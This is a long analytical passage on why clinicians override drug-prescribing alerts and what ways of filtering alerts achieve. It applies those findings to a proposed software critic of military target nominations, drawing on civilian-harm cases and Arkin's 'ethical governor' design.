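The Leuven hospital's software could check whether a patient was due to take both anti-clotting drugs at once. It could then drop the many false alarms that appeared during a switch from one drug to the other and still warn of real overlaps, which would serve both the doctors who valued the alert and those who did not. This would improve the rule that triggers the alert, regardless of how the alert looks or how hard it is to dismiss.

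Doctors may still ignore alerts after a hospital removes unimportant ones, as Bryant found at a hospital system that had already worked to reduce them. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had also screened out many minor drug interactions, yet prescribers overrode most of the remaining alerts. Some hospitals have had better results by using facts about each patient to decide whether to warn, though few researchers have checked how many warnings about real dangers these filters suppress.

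### Drugs the patient has already taken

Doctors often override allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already tolerated, so software could check the hospital's records for earlier doses. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined how often that would help at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. In 2023 the software there showed 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

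Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers concluded that the software might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

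The lower figure is the better guide. In the other 18%, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy entry, so that dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Even a later dose does not prove that the patient tolerates the drug. The researchers assumed that it did, without checking for reactions, and some patients may have received the drug through desensitization, in which staff begin with tiny doses and increase them slowly. Patients can also react to some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, after tolerating them earlier, so the researchers suggest exempting such drugs from the filter. They also suggest replacing the pop-up with a passive alert that shows the patient's history with the drug.

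The hospital did not suppress any alerts for this study, so nobody knows whether clinicians would have paid more attention to the rest. The existing figures are not encouraging, because clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Suppressing the first group would still leave about 30,000 alerts a year.

Clinicians may have had good reasons for dismissing those too, since many related drugs carry little risk of a shared allergy. But habit may also have contributed. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason to get past it.

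### Showing a laboratory result or acting on it

Laboratory results can make drug-interaction alerts more specific. Some drug combinations raise the level of potassium in the blood, which can disturb the heartbeat or stop the heart. The danger is greater if the patient's potassium is already high. *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (Pharmacy Times, 2013) describes a six-month trial in which Duke, Li and Dexter tested whether doctors would heed these alerts more often if they could see the patient's results. They randomly assigned 1,029 outpatient doctors to get either ordinary alerts or alerts that also showed the latest potassium and creatinine results.

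| Patients | Ordinary alerts heeded | Alerts with results heeded |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (raised potassium or creatinine) | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Normal risk | 18.6% | 14.6% |

Showing doctors the results made no significant difference to how often they heeded alerts for high-risk patients, but it made them heed alerts for normal-risk patients less often. Some doctors seem to have taken a normal result as a reason to go ahead, which was often sensible.

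Duke's team reviewed the records of the ten patients with the highest starting potassium who received both drugs despite the alert. Four developed hyperkalaemia, a dangerously high potassium level, and two of those four were admitted to hospital. None of the ten patients with the lowest starting potassium developed it. The main results may exaggerate how often doctors disregarded the alerts, because the trial measured only whether patients received both drugs, so a doctor who prescribed both but lowered a dose or ordered another blood test counted as ignoring the alert.

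The trial suggests that better information alone is not enough. A doctor who dismisses alerts unread will not see the result that makes one of them different. In their Pharmacy Times article, the pharmacy professors Horn and Hansten suggest using more urgent wording and colours, and requiring doctors to justify going ahead. Asking for a reason had no measurable benefit in the painkiller trial described earlier, so it may work better to use the result to determine whether the alert appears at all.

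The software at UZ Brussel, a Belgian university hospital, used to tell doctors never to combine certain drugs that raise potassium. The hospital changed it to check the patient's recent potassium level first, then give the same warning, advise the doctor to monitor potassium, or show nothing. *Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* reports that the number of alerts fell by 92.8% and acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5%.

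Part of that rise comes from a change in what counted as acceptance. Under the old system, a doctor who prescribed both drugs and monitored the patient's potassium counted as overriding the alert. Under the new one, the same doctor counted as accepting it if the software had advised monitoring. The new measure is fairer, because the alert now recommended something a careful doctor might do anyway, but the change makes the two rates hard to compare. The rise was smaller, from 24.4% to 87.6%, when the researchers counted the drugs patients received instead of those doctors prescribed.

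The data are too imprecise to establish the researchers' conclusion that the change preserved patient safety. The odds of hyperkalaemia were 9% higher afterwards, but the confidence interval ran from 83% lower to almost seven times as high. This kind of filter can also rely on an old result. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail after a normal potassium test, the software may not issue an alert when the drug combination becomes dangerous.

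*Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* extends the approach to eight serious interactions. In tests on past records from one urban hospital, rules that used patient data could have removed more than half of the interruptive alerts overall, and nearly all of them for two of the interactions. Before using such rules, a hospital would need experts to review a sample of the cases in which the software gave no alert, because the number of alerts removed does not show how many of those alerts were needed.

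### Alerts based on a patient's genes

Doctors heed some highly specific alerts most of the time. An enzyme made from the CYP2C9 gene breaks down ibuprofen and several similar painkillers. In people with certain versions of the gene, these drugs can build up and make side effects such as stomach bleeding more likely. Sanford Health, an American hospital group, alerts doctors who prescribe one of these painkillers to a patient whose genetic test found such a version.

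Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, examined 2,361 such alerts from May 2020 to December 2024. Doctors accepted 1,479 of them (62.6%). Acceptance depended greatly on whether the patient had taken nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs before.

| Patient's last prescription for one of these painkillers | Alerts accepted |
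|---|---|
| None on record | 96.1% |
| More than 409 days earlier | 70.8% |
| Less than 409 days earlier | 25.1% |

The alert tells doctors something about the patient that they may well not know. If the patient has recently taken the drug, doctors have some evidence of their own and usually rely on it, as they do with allergies. Massmann and colleagues suggest that the rule should take earlier prescriptions into account. The case for this is weaker than with allergies because the most serious side effects of these painkillers tend to come with long use at high doses, so a patient who has had no trouble for six months may still be at risk.

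The alert also removed the painkiller by default, so agreeing took less effort than disagreeing. The researchers defined acceptance broadly, counting every response except keeping the same drug at the same dose. In 43% of responses, the doctor removed the painkiller and ordered nothing instead.

Most of these patients break the drugs down somewhat slowly, and the guidelines generally recommend a lower dose for them, but only 2.6% of responses were dose changes. Ordering an opioid instead also counted as acceptance, although doctors were often using a preset group of orders and would probably have prescribed the opioid anyway. The high acceptance rate therefore shows that doctors responded to the alert, but not that their patients got better treatment.

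### Warning only of high-risk interactions

Tailoring alerts to the clinical setting can also make them more relevant. Intensive care staff already watch patients closely, so many warnings that help on an ordinary ward may add little there. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of alerts designed for intensive care. In its stepped-wedge design, units switch to the new system at different times in random order, so researchers can compare units that have switched with those still waiting.

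Patients in nine intensive care units received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only of high-risk interactions, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from an American organisation of nurse leaders. This is better evidence than a rise in alert acceptance, like the one at Johns Hopkins Bayview, because it measures what patients received.

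In *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026) tested passive alerts for major drug interactions in India. They worked with HealthPlix, which employs Majumdar and runs the country's largest electronic record system for doctors. In mid-2022 they randomly assigned 473 doctors in single-doctor clinics to receive the alerts and 1,228 to continue without them.

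When a doctor prescribed two drugs that interact, the entry for the first turned light red and a warning sign appeared beside the second. A line at the bottom of the screen named the interacting ingredients. The doctor could finish the prescription without responding to the warning.

Over the following month, the alerts reduced major interactions by an estimated 8.6%. Doctors who received them went from 2.16 major interactions a day to 1.98, while the comparison group barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.46. The effect was similar in all five weeks, with no sign of fading. Doctors also saw as many patients as before and took no longer over prescriptions.

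The reviews of interruptive alerts described earlier had no randomized trials of passive alerts to draw on, so this experiment adds evidence they lacked. Doctors still prescribed more than nine in ten of the interacting drug combinations they would have prescribed without the alerts, but the alerts measurably changed prescribing and took almost none of the doctors' time.

Shao and colleagues also argue that doctors learned to avoid dangerous drug pairs without waiting for an alert. They left out prescriptions that doctors had corrected after an alert, and found fewer interactions in the remaining prescriptions than in the comparison group's. But the corrected prescriptions all began with an interaction, so leaving them out would lower the count even if doctors had learned nothing.

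The researchers report further, ambiguous evidence of learning. Doctors who got the alerts wrote about 0.49 more prescriptions a day that were free of interactions when first written, but they also saw about 0.48 more patients a day, which could account for nearly all of the increase. Interactions among uncorrected prescriptions took several days to fall, which is consistent with gradual learning, but doctors may have needed those days to notice the new warnings.

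The benefit to patients is uncertain too. Shao and colleagues estimate that the alerts could save 134 lives and US$4.8 million in hospital costs a year, but they calculated these figures from the fall in interactions and did not measure injuries. They also counted every major interaction as an error, although some patients need both drugs. The number of patients who returned within seven days did not change significantly.

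### Choosing who gets the alert

Even an accurate alert is of little use to a clinician who rarely makes the mistake it warns about. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published in 2026, tested an alert about antipsychotic drugs for patients with dementia. Doctors sometimes use these drugs to sedate patients whose behaviour is hard to manage, despite serious risks. The alert described the risk of death and linked to advice for carers on other approaches. If the doctor went ahead, the software suggested a lower dose and a shorter course.

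CTSA's *Can digital alerts curb antipsychotic prescribing in dementia care*, a news item from a US research programme, describes a trial of 146 clinicians and 139 patients over 19 months. The alert did not significantly reduce antipsychotic prescribing overall, but its effect was larger among clinicians who usually prescribed more of these drugs. Lead author Catherine Sarkisian said that "broad alerts may be too blunt an instrument" and that future alerts might work better if they focused on heavier prescribers.

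Showing the alert only to heavy prescribers would spare other clinicians an interruption. But the trial had fewer patients than clinicians, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. Heavy prescribers also have more to cut, so the same percentage reduction would remove more pills among them. And doctors who seldom prescribe these drugs, and may know less about their dangers, would get no warning.

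A hospital can also send an alert to a pharmacist. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* reviewed five studies of alerts in pharmacy software, and all five reported benefits. One was a randomized trial of alerts that compared prescriptions with laboratory results. In the group with alerts, 33% of the prescriptions checked were inappropriate, versus 49% under usual care.

Pharmacists already check prescriptions as part of their job, so an alert fits their work better than that of a doctor in the middle of a consultation. They can also discard false alarms before contacting the doctor. In Leuven and Shanghai, doctors often accepted a pharmacist's objection after dismissing the software's alert. But reviewing alerts takes pharmacists' time, and too many can overload them as well, as may have happened before the San Francisco overdose.

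### Repairing and removing alerts

A rule that worked well when a hospital introduced it may not stay useful. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from January to June 2023. They left out drug-interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

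An expert panel of more than 30 staff considered why clinicians overrode the worst of these alerts. One reminded doctors to check which medicines a patient took at home, but it often appeared before the pharmacist had finished the same check. Clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come into hospital for something else. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

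Better timing could fix the first alert at little risk. The second is harder to fix, because a rule that considered only the reason for admission might miss a suicidal patient admitted for a broken leg. The panel linked four of the eight most persistent problem alerts to regulatory requirements, which limit the hospital's freedom to remove them.

Overrides of another alert, about patients who needed isolation for an infection, rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software. The rise came at about the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and judging from interviews with staff, that change was one of the causes. A hospital therefore has to keep monitoring its alerts even when nobody has changed the rules.

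*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme in which Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked clinicians to help improve its alerts. Each participant chose an alert and studied its rule, its override record and the medical evidence behind it. Participants also asked colleagues who often received the alert what was wrong with it, then proposed changes and tested them. The best performers won gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy.

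In two three-month rounds during 2020, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 unchanged. Alerts had been appearing 488,425 times a week, and the changes cut that by about 71,000, or roughly 15%. One participant, a family doctor with no certification in building alerts, accounted for 40,813 of the 71,000 by dealing with a single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness.

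Only about 9% of Vanderbilt's alerts interrupted anyone, so the programme may have prevented far fewer interruptions than the total suggests. McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts appeared, not whether any patient missed care because of a change. The programme also depended on volunteers, some of whom spent 20 hours or more on it.

Clinicians do not hold every alert to the same standard of accuracy. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician said that for more serious things, "having false positives is tolerable". This fits the earlier threshold formula, in which a more serious danger justifies heeding a less reliable alert.

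### Filters that learn from overrides

Reviewing alerts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it with machine learning. They train a model on past alerts, including details such as the drug, the patient and the prescriber, to predict whether a clinician will override a new one. If the predicted chance of an override is high enough, the software hides the alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, says that filters that learn each prescriber's habits were feasible in single-site studies.

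The main objection is that such a model learns what clinicians do, including their mistakes. The large outpatient study described earlier shows how much harm this could cause. Suppose a filter used only the type of alert and hid any type that clinicians overrode more than 75% of the time.

| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | Hide |
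| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | Hide |

Hiding the allergy alerts would remove mostly false alarms, but hiding the kidney alerts would make a common mistake permanent and remove the warning in the 22% of cases where clinicians had heeded it. A real filter would use more information than the type of alert, but it would have the same weakness wherever clinicians were often wrong. A targeting critic trained on officers' dismissals could likewise learn not to flag the errors that officers make most often.

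A model's accuracy at predicting overrides is also a poor measure of its safety. At the Alabama hospital, a model that always predicted an override would have been correct for 98.9% of allergy alerts, but it would have hidden all of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* objects more generally that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions.

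Such a model's mistakes are also hard to detect, because clinicians cannot respond to an alert they never see. A hospital could still show clinicians a random sample of the alerts the model would hide, or train the model on expert judgments of which alerts were right. Expert reviews are expensive, which is why developers are tempted to use overrides instead.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to learn from overrides without assuming that the clinician is right. The method is meant for software that recommends treatments for chronic illness, but it could also apply to a critic. It borrows from chatbot training, in which people choose the better of two answers and a model learns from their choices. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to the choices of clinicians who are more skilled in the relevant area.

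Let R(r) be the value of the recommended treatment and R(a) the value of the clinician's alternative. The weight β rises with the clinician's skill. The chance that the clinician prefers the alternative is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [R(a) − R(r)])).

In an invented example, suppose the recommended treatment is better by one unit. A skilled clinician with a β of 4 would reject it about 2% of the time, and a novice with a β of 0.5 about 38% of the time. The novice's rejection is therefore weak evidence about which treatment is better.

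Singh and colleagues want to prevent what they call "suppression bias", in which software stops giving advice that is correct but difficult to follow. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to start patients on it. A simple model would rate the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it.

The formula alone does not solve this problem. If β is positive, the chance of rejecting the better treatment cannot exceed 50%, but 70% of the doctors in the example reject it. The proposed system therefore has a second model that estimates each clinician's skill and can identify doctors who need support with the treatment.

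That model would have to infer why each clinician disagreed. The proposal lists five possible reasons: the clinician had extra information, judged the evidence differently, lacked time, had to follow a local rule or lacked the skill. Clinicians do not sort their overrides into these categories, and the reasons they pick from a menu are often unreliable.

The system also needs data on what happened to patients afterwards, which are easier to collect in long-term care than after a single prescribing alert. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, say they are still testing the framework's predictions.

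### Language models as checkers

Language models can read typed notes as well as coded entries, so they could give alerts some of the context that ordinary rules lack. The Alabama researchers suggest having a language model search the notes for a bad reaction to an earlier dose before the software hides an allergy alert. They say that studies of language models in this field had not yet used individual patients' data to decide which alerts to suppress.

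Researchers at Vanderbilt have used language models to help people improve alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* used a model to summarise 3,919 comments that clinicians had typed when responding to eight alerts. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* compared ChatGPT's suggestions for improving seven alerts with those people had made in the Clickbusters programme. These uses are fairly safe because someone can reject a bad summary or suggestion before it affects a patient.

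A model that checks prescriptions directly needs a stricter test that reports both the errors it misses and the sound prescriptions it flags. The share of faulty prescriptions in the test also matters, because errors are much rarer on a ward than in many tests. If a model catches 95% of faulty prescriptions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, 95% of its warnings will be right in a test where half the prescriptions are faulty, but only about 16% will be right on a ward where 1% are. A hospital should therefore test the model on its own everyday prescriptions, and have pharmacists check a sample of those the model passes, before letting it decide which warnings doctors see.

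## Would a critic of target nominations be ignored?

The hospital evidence suggests an argument against building a targeting critic at all:

1. Clinicians override most prescribing alerts because few orders are faulty, many alerts are wrong or repeated, and clinicians seldom see the harm that a good alert prevents.
2. A targeting critic would have the same features.
3. Officers would therefore ignore it.

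Prescribing alerts do change some decisions, so even if the comparison is sound, it could show at most that officers would override most of a critic's objections, not that they would ignore all of them. Overriding most of them might be a failure or good judgment, depending on which ones they overrode.

The comparison also rests on uneven evidence. Researchers have studied prescribing alerts for decades, but much of what we can say about a critic of target nominations is inferred from individual cases, proposals and one relevant experiment.

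| Feature | What hospital studies found | What is known about targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are faulty | Low, so most alerts are false alarms | No public figures |
| Accuracy of the critic | Poor where the software lacks data about the patient | Proposals and prototypes, but no public error rates |
| Cost of heeding an objection | Often small, but a blocked order can delay treatment | Anything from a short delay to lost lives |
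| Repetition | Clinicians override nearly all repeats of a drug alert they have already overridden | Depends on the design |
| Feedback on errors | Sparse | Probably sparser, judging by investigations of civilian deaths |
| Accountability for an override | Asking for a reason has little effect | Detailed proposals |
| Review by a second person | Doctors often accept a pharmacist's objection | Formal approval for planned attacks, often missing for urgent ones |

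### Two hundred nominations

As an invented example, suppose officers submit 200 nominations to a critic that flags 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The critic's usefulness depends heavily on how many of the nominations are faulty.

| | 10% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty nominations | 20 | 2 |
| True objections | 16 | 1.6 |
| Missed faults | 4 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 18 | 19.8 |
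| Share of objections that are right | 47% | 7.5% |

The fractions are averages over many batches of 200. If 10% of nominations are faulty, almost half the objections are right, and an officer would be foolish to dismiss them unread. If 1% are faulty, about one objection in 13 is right, a share similar to that of the drug alerts in the Swedish study.

The real rates are not public. The largest body of related evidence comes from CNA, an American research organisation that advised coalition forces in Afghanistan. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half of the Afghan incidents, forces had attacked civilians they mistook for a military target.

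That does not mean that half of all nominations were faulty, because the incidents include only attacks that harmed civilians. CNA also tracked the share of strikes that caused civilian harm. That is closer to a base rate of faulty nominations but still differs from it, because a sound nomination can lead to civilian deaths if the weapon misses, and a faulty one isn't counted if someone withdraws it before the strike.

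The base rate of bad nominations would also depend on when the critic examined them. Planned attacks go through formal approval, which may include an estimate of likely civilian casualties and a check against a list of protected sites. If those reviews remove most of the bad nominations, a critic that comes after them will find few faults and raise mostly false alarms. Its alarms would be right more often if it came before the reviews, and heeding them would be less disruptive because nobody would yet have committed aircraft to the attack.

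A late check can catch errors that an early one can't. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that an attack may take place days or weeks after the casualty estimate, and civilians may have moved in by then. A nomination can therefore become faulty after everyone has approved it, just as a drug order can prove unsafe when a nurse later records an allergy.

### What the software could check

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four alerts as starting points. Each concerns something that people preparing an attack have overlooked. The last column gives plausible causes of false alarms.

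| Alert | What the software would look for | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians entering the area | People near the target who were not there before | The newcomers are fighters |
| Change since the casualty estimate | Differences between old and new images, such as extra vehicles by a building | The change has nothing to do with civilians |
| Swapped target | Signs that the vehicle under surveillance is not the original one | The same vehicle looks different from a new angle |
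| Protected symbol | A red cross, red crescent or similar sign | The site has lost its legal protection |

The first alert addresses one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack, which makes it harder to notice someone walking into the area. Forces in Afghanistan had earlier tried to prevent this by switching to a wider view before deciding to fire. Software could monitor the wider area while the operator focuses on the target.

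A critic of target nominations would have a better chance of being heeded than a plain drug-interaction rule, because its alert would report something new about the particular case. New information seems to have persuaded the doctors who received genetic alerts at Sanford Health. It is reasonable to expect officers to respond the same way, though this is an inference.

An alert that correctly detects a protected symbol can still be a false alarm, because, as Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge, a hospital may have lost its protection or someone may be displaying the symbol unlawfully to deter an attack. They also report that Australian forces have shown in field experiments that this kind of software is useful. But an enemy who learned what triggered the critic could deliberately cause false alarms, a problem that hospitals do not have with drug alerts.

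CNA has also examined whether such alerts could have prevented the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The strike hit a car whose driver the military believed to be a suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike also killed members of a family in the courtyard where the car had stopped. An alert about people nearby might have given commanders a reason to wait.

Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest software that looks for evidence of civilian life. The car had reportedly visited the aid organisation's premises that day. US analysts routinely considered visits to suspected enemy sites, but they had no equivalent process for visits that suggested a person was harmless. A critic could therefore help by searching for evidence against the nomination, which its supporters have less reason to look for.

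A software critic could catch such a mistake only if the evidence reached it. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the US Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul mistake. Software watching the same poor video might have missed the family too. A critic may often make the same errors as the people it is meant to correct, because both depend on the same sources.

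Adding AI to targeting does not necessarily protect civilians. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, uses AI to analyse drone video and other intelligence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not show that a critic would fail, because Maven helps people find targets rather than check them, and much else may have changed in Somalia at the time. But it does mean that a critic's benefit would have to be demonstrated in use.

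### The cost of heeding an objection

An operator can heed a targeting critic without cancelling the attack, for example by taking a second look or giving another warning. Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the two were children. In another case, a soldier at a checkpoint fired a second warning flare at an approaching car, and the driver stopped.

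These are examples of what the US military calls tactical patience, which means taking time to check a target when the situation allows. The earlier threshold formula shows why this patience matters so much for a critic. The formula is C ÷ (C + B), where C is the loss from pausing a sound attack and B is the gain from pausing a faulty one.

If a pause does a hundredth as much harm as it prevents when the nomination is faulty, it is worthwhile whenever the objection has more than about a 1% chance of being right. Even the critic whose objections are right 7.5% of the time is well above that threshold. But if soldiers are under fire and a pause could lead to as many deaths as a mistaken attack, the threshold is 50%. An officer might then reasonably reject an objection from the better critic, who is right 47% of the time.

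A critic therefore has the best chance of being heeded when the attack is planned and the target is a building, because there is time to check the critic's objections. The Berlin experiments with alarms support this by analogy, because the students rarely ignored even very unreliable alarms when they could check them easily. A nomination of a moving vehicle leaves much less time for checking.

Officers may also overestimate how urgent an attack is. CNA found that some air strikes in Afghanistan began in self-defence but continued after the danger had passed, without the approval required for attacks not made in self-defence. A critic could alert officers that the emergency was over, but they would be least inclined to stop at that moment.

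Doctors and officers also differ in whom their mistakes could harm. A doctor puts the same patient at risk by wrongly heeding an alert or wrongly overriding it. An officer who wrongly heeds an objection may endanger comrades, while wrongly overriding one may kill strangers. Officers could therefore give strangers' deaths less weight than a neutral observer would, and demand a more accurate critic before they would listen.

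Psychology offers some support for the idea that officers would heed a critic. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act, which would favour calling off an attack when in doubt. But *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, reports a concern that decision-support software may strengthen people's bias towards action. Neither claim comes from studying how officers respond to a critic, so it is unclear which tendency would be stronger.

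### The warnings before the Minab strike

The closest known case to a targeting critic being overridden involves notes in a database. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. *CNN* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, puts the number of children killed at 168.

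According to Anadolu's summary of a CNN report, three people familiar with the matter said that senior commanders had disregarded information in the database showing that the intelligence on targets in Iran was very old. Intelligence and military officials had also exchanged messages about reviewing targets that rested on years-old intelligence. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) reports that Bloomberg also pointed to outdated data, along with satellite images and the Maven system, but put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

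If CNN's account is right, the case shows that commanders can go ahead despite a correct and serious warning, but not why they did. They may never have opened the notes, or they may have knowingly accepted the risk. They may also have seen the same warning on so many targets that it no longer seemed informative, which would be most like what happens in hospitals.

A warning that a target's data are old would probably have a low predictive value, because few buildings become schools or otherwise change use. Suppose that 1,000 targets carried such a warning and ten of them had changed use. Only 1% of the warnings would then point to a real error. The sensible response is to review each site again, which is a much smaller burden than cancelling an attack. A commander who cancelled every attack would lose 990 sound targets.

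Repetition could also weaken this kind of warning. The critic would have to recheck a nomination before the attack to catch recent changes, so the same objection might appear several times. Repeating an objection only when new information has arrived might avoid this, although nobody appears to have tested that design in targeting.

### Why errors are hard to confirm

When a patient reacts badly to a drug, staff can usually test the patient's blood, stop the drug and see whether the symptoms go away. Even so, the intensive care researchers described earlier could say only that a drug was a possible cause of most of the injuries they found.

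After an air strike, the attackers may have no access to the site, and the explosion may have destroyed the evidence. They may never have seen the people inside a building. If they mistook civilians for fighters, they may record the dead as enemies and the attack as a success, which would make the nomination look right.

Official investigations can also be slow. The investigation into the Minab strike began in March 2026, and investigators interviewed service members, but the military had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's reporting on the delay. An officer who overrode a warning in February could have handled many more nominations before learning anything from that case.

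Poor feedback can lead an armed force to correct the wrong problem. Between 2006 and 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, commanders assumed that civilians were dying because they were near real targets. But often the supposed targets were themselves civilians, and taking more care to avoid bystanders could not have protected them.

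The same history shows that better feedback is possible. Coalition forces began recording incidents in late 2008, and CNA began analysing them for patterns in 2009. Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year after commanders changed their rules and guidance. In January 2011, CNA noticed that the rate of harm was rising for several types of operation, and it fell again after headquarters made further changes. CNA was assessing the results of its own advice, without a comparison group, but its account still suggests that armed forces can learn from such errors.

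Feedback can also mislead people about warnings themselves. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had injured civilians. The analysis later showed that civilian harm had increased overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. The forces could see the injuries the shots caused but not the deaths they prevented. Commanders could make the same mistake with a critic if they remembered each target that escaped during a pause but had no record of the families who survived because of a pause.

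### Arkin's rules for an override

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed one of the most detailed critics of lethal decisions, which he called an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. He intended it for armed robots, so it examines a machine's proposal to fire rather than a human's nomination of a target. But his rules for people who disagree with it would also suit a targeting critic.

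The governor first compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it would break one. It then checks whether the orders require an attack, because Arkin did not think permission was enough. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a firing position that would keep civilian harm acceptable given the target's importance. If it finds none, the robot may not fire.

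In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. In another, it allowed an attack on a convoy but chose a firing position that spared a nearby hospital and a block of flats. The attack could still have killed the people in a taxi. The prototype assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, so the simulations did not test how it would handle a misidentified target like the one in Kabul.

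Arkin also planned two controls that would let people overrule the governor. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that one would work like a "big red button" marked "don't shoot". The other would let a person order an attack that the robot had refused. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan made the second control much harder to use.

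| Governor's decision | Operator's response | Result | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Accepts | The weapon stays locked | Nothing |
| Do not fire | Overrides | The weapon can fire | Confirm each violation and get a second person's authorisation |
| Fire | Accepts | The weapon can fire | Nothing |
| Fire | Overrides | The weapon stays locked | Press stop |

An operator who wanted to override a refusal would first see every rule that the attack might break, with an explanation and sometimes an expert's opinion on similar cases. The operator would have to tick off each rule separately. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, would then have to send separate authorisation codes. The system would immediately notify higher authorities and send a record to military lawyers and international authorities.

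This is a near-hard stop with unusually strong accountability. The Philadelphia trial suggests it would change behaviour, although the password system in Hokkaido shows that involving a second person does not necessarily prevent most overrides. Ticking off the rules by itself might add as little as asking doctors for a reason did.

A block can also stop a justified action, as it did in Philadelphia. Arkin and colleagues accepted that risk, and even suggested it might be wise to leave out the override so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That makes sense for a robot with no life of its own to protect, but it is harder to defend if soldiers are waiting for the robot's help.

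The second authorisation is also a weak safeguard when both people want the attack. One of Arkin and colleagues' test scenarios came from video of an American helicopter crew who fired on three men planting a bomb. Someone then instructed the pilot to kill a wounded survivor. If the operator's superior orders the attack and also enters the second code, that code adds no independent judgment. A legal adviser outside the chain of command would be a better choice to enter it.

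Arkin and colleagues tested whether their prototype displayed the right warnings, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. It did in both scenarios. The test did not show whether the warnings made people follow the laws of war more closely, which the team was still studying.

### Would officers listen to a second opinion?

Kahn and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the behaviour that matters. In May 2025, they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After they answered, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the cadets could then keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

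The person therefore decided first, as with a critic, but the adviser also responded when it agreed. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether its advice was correct.

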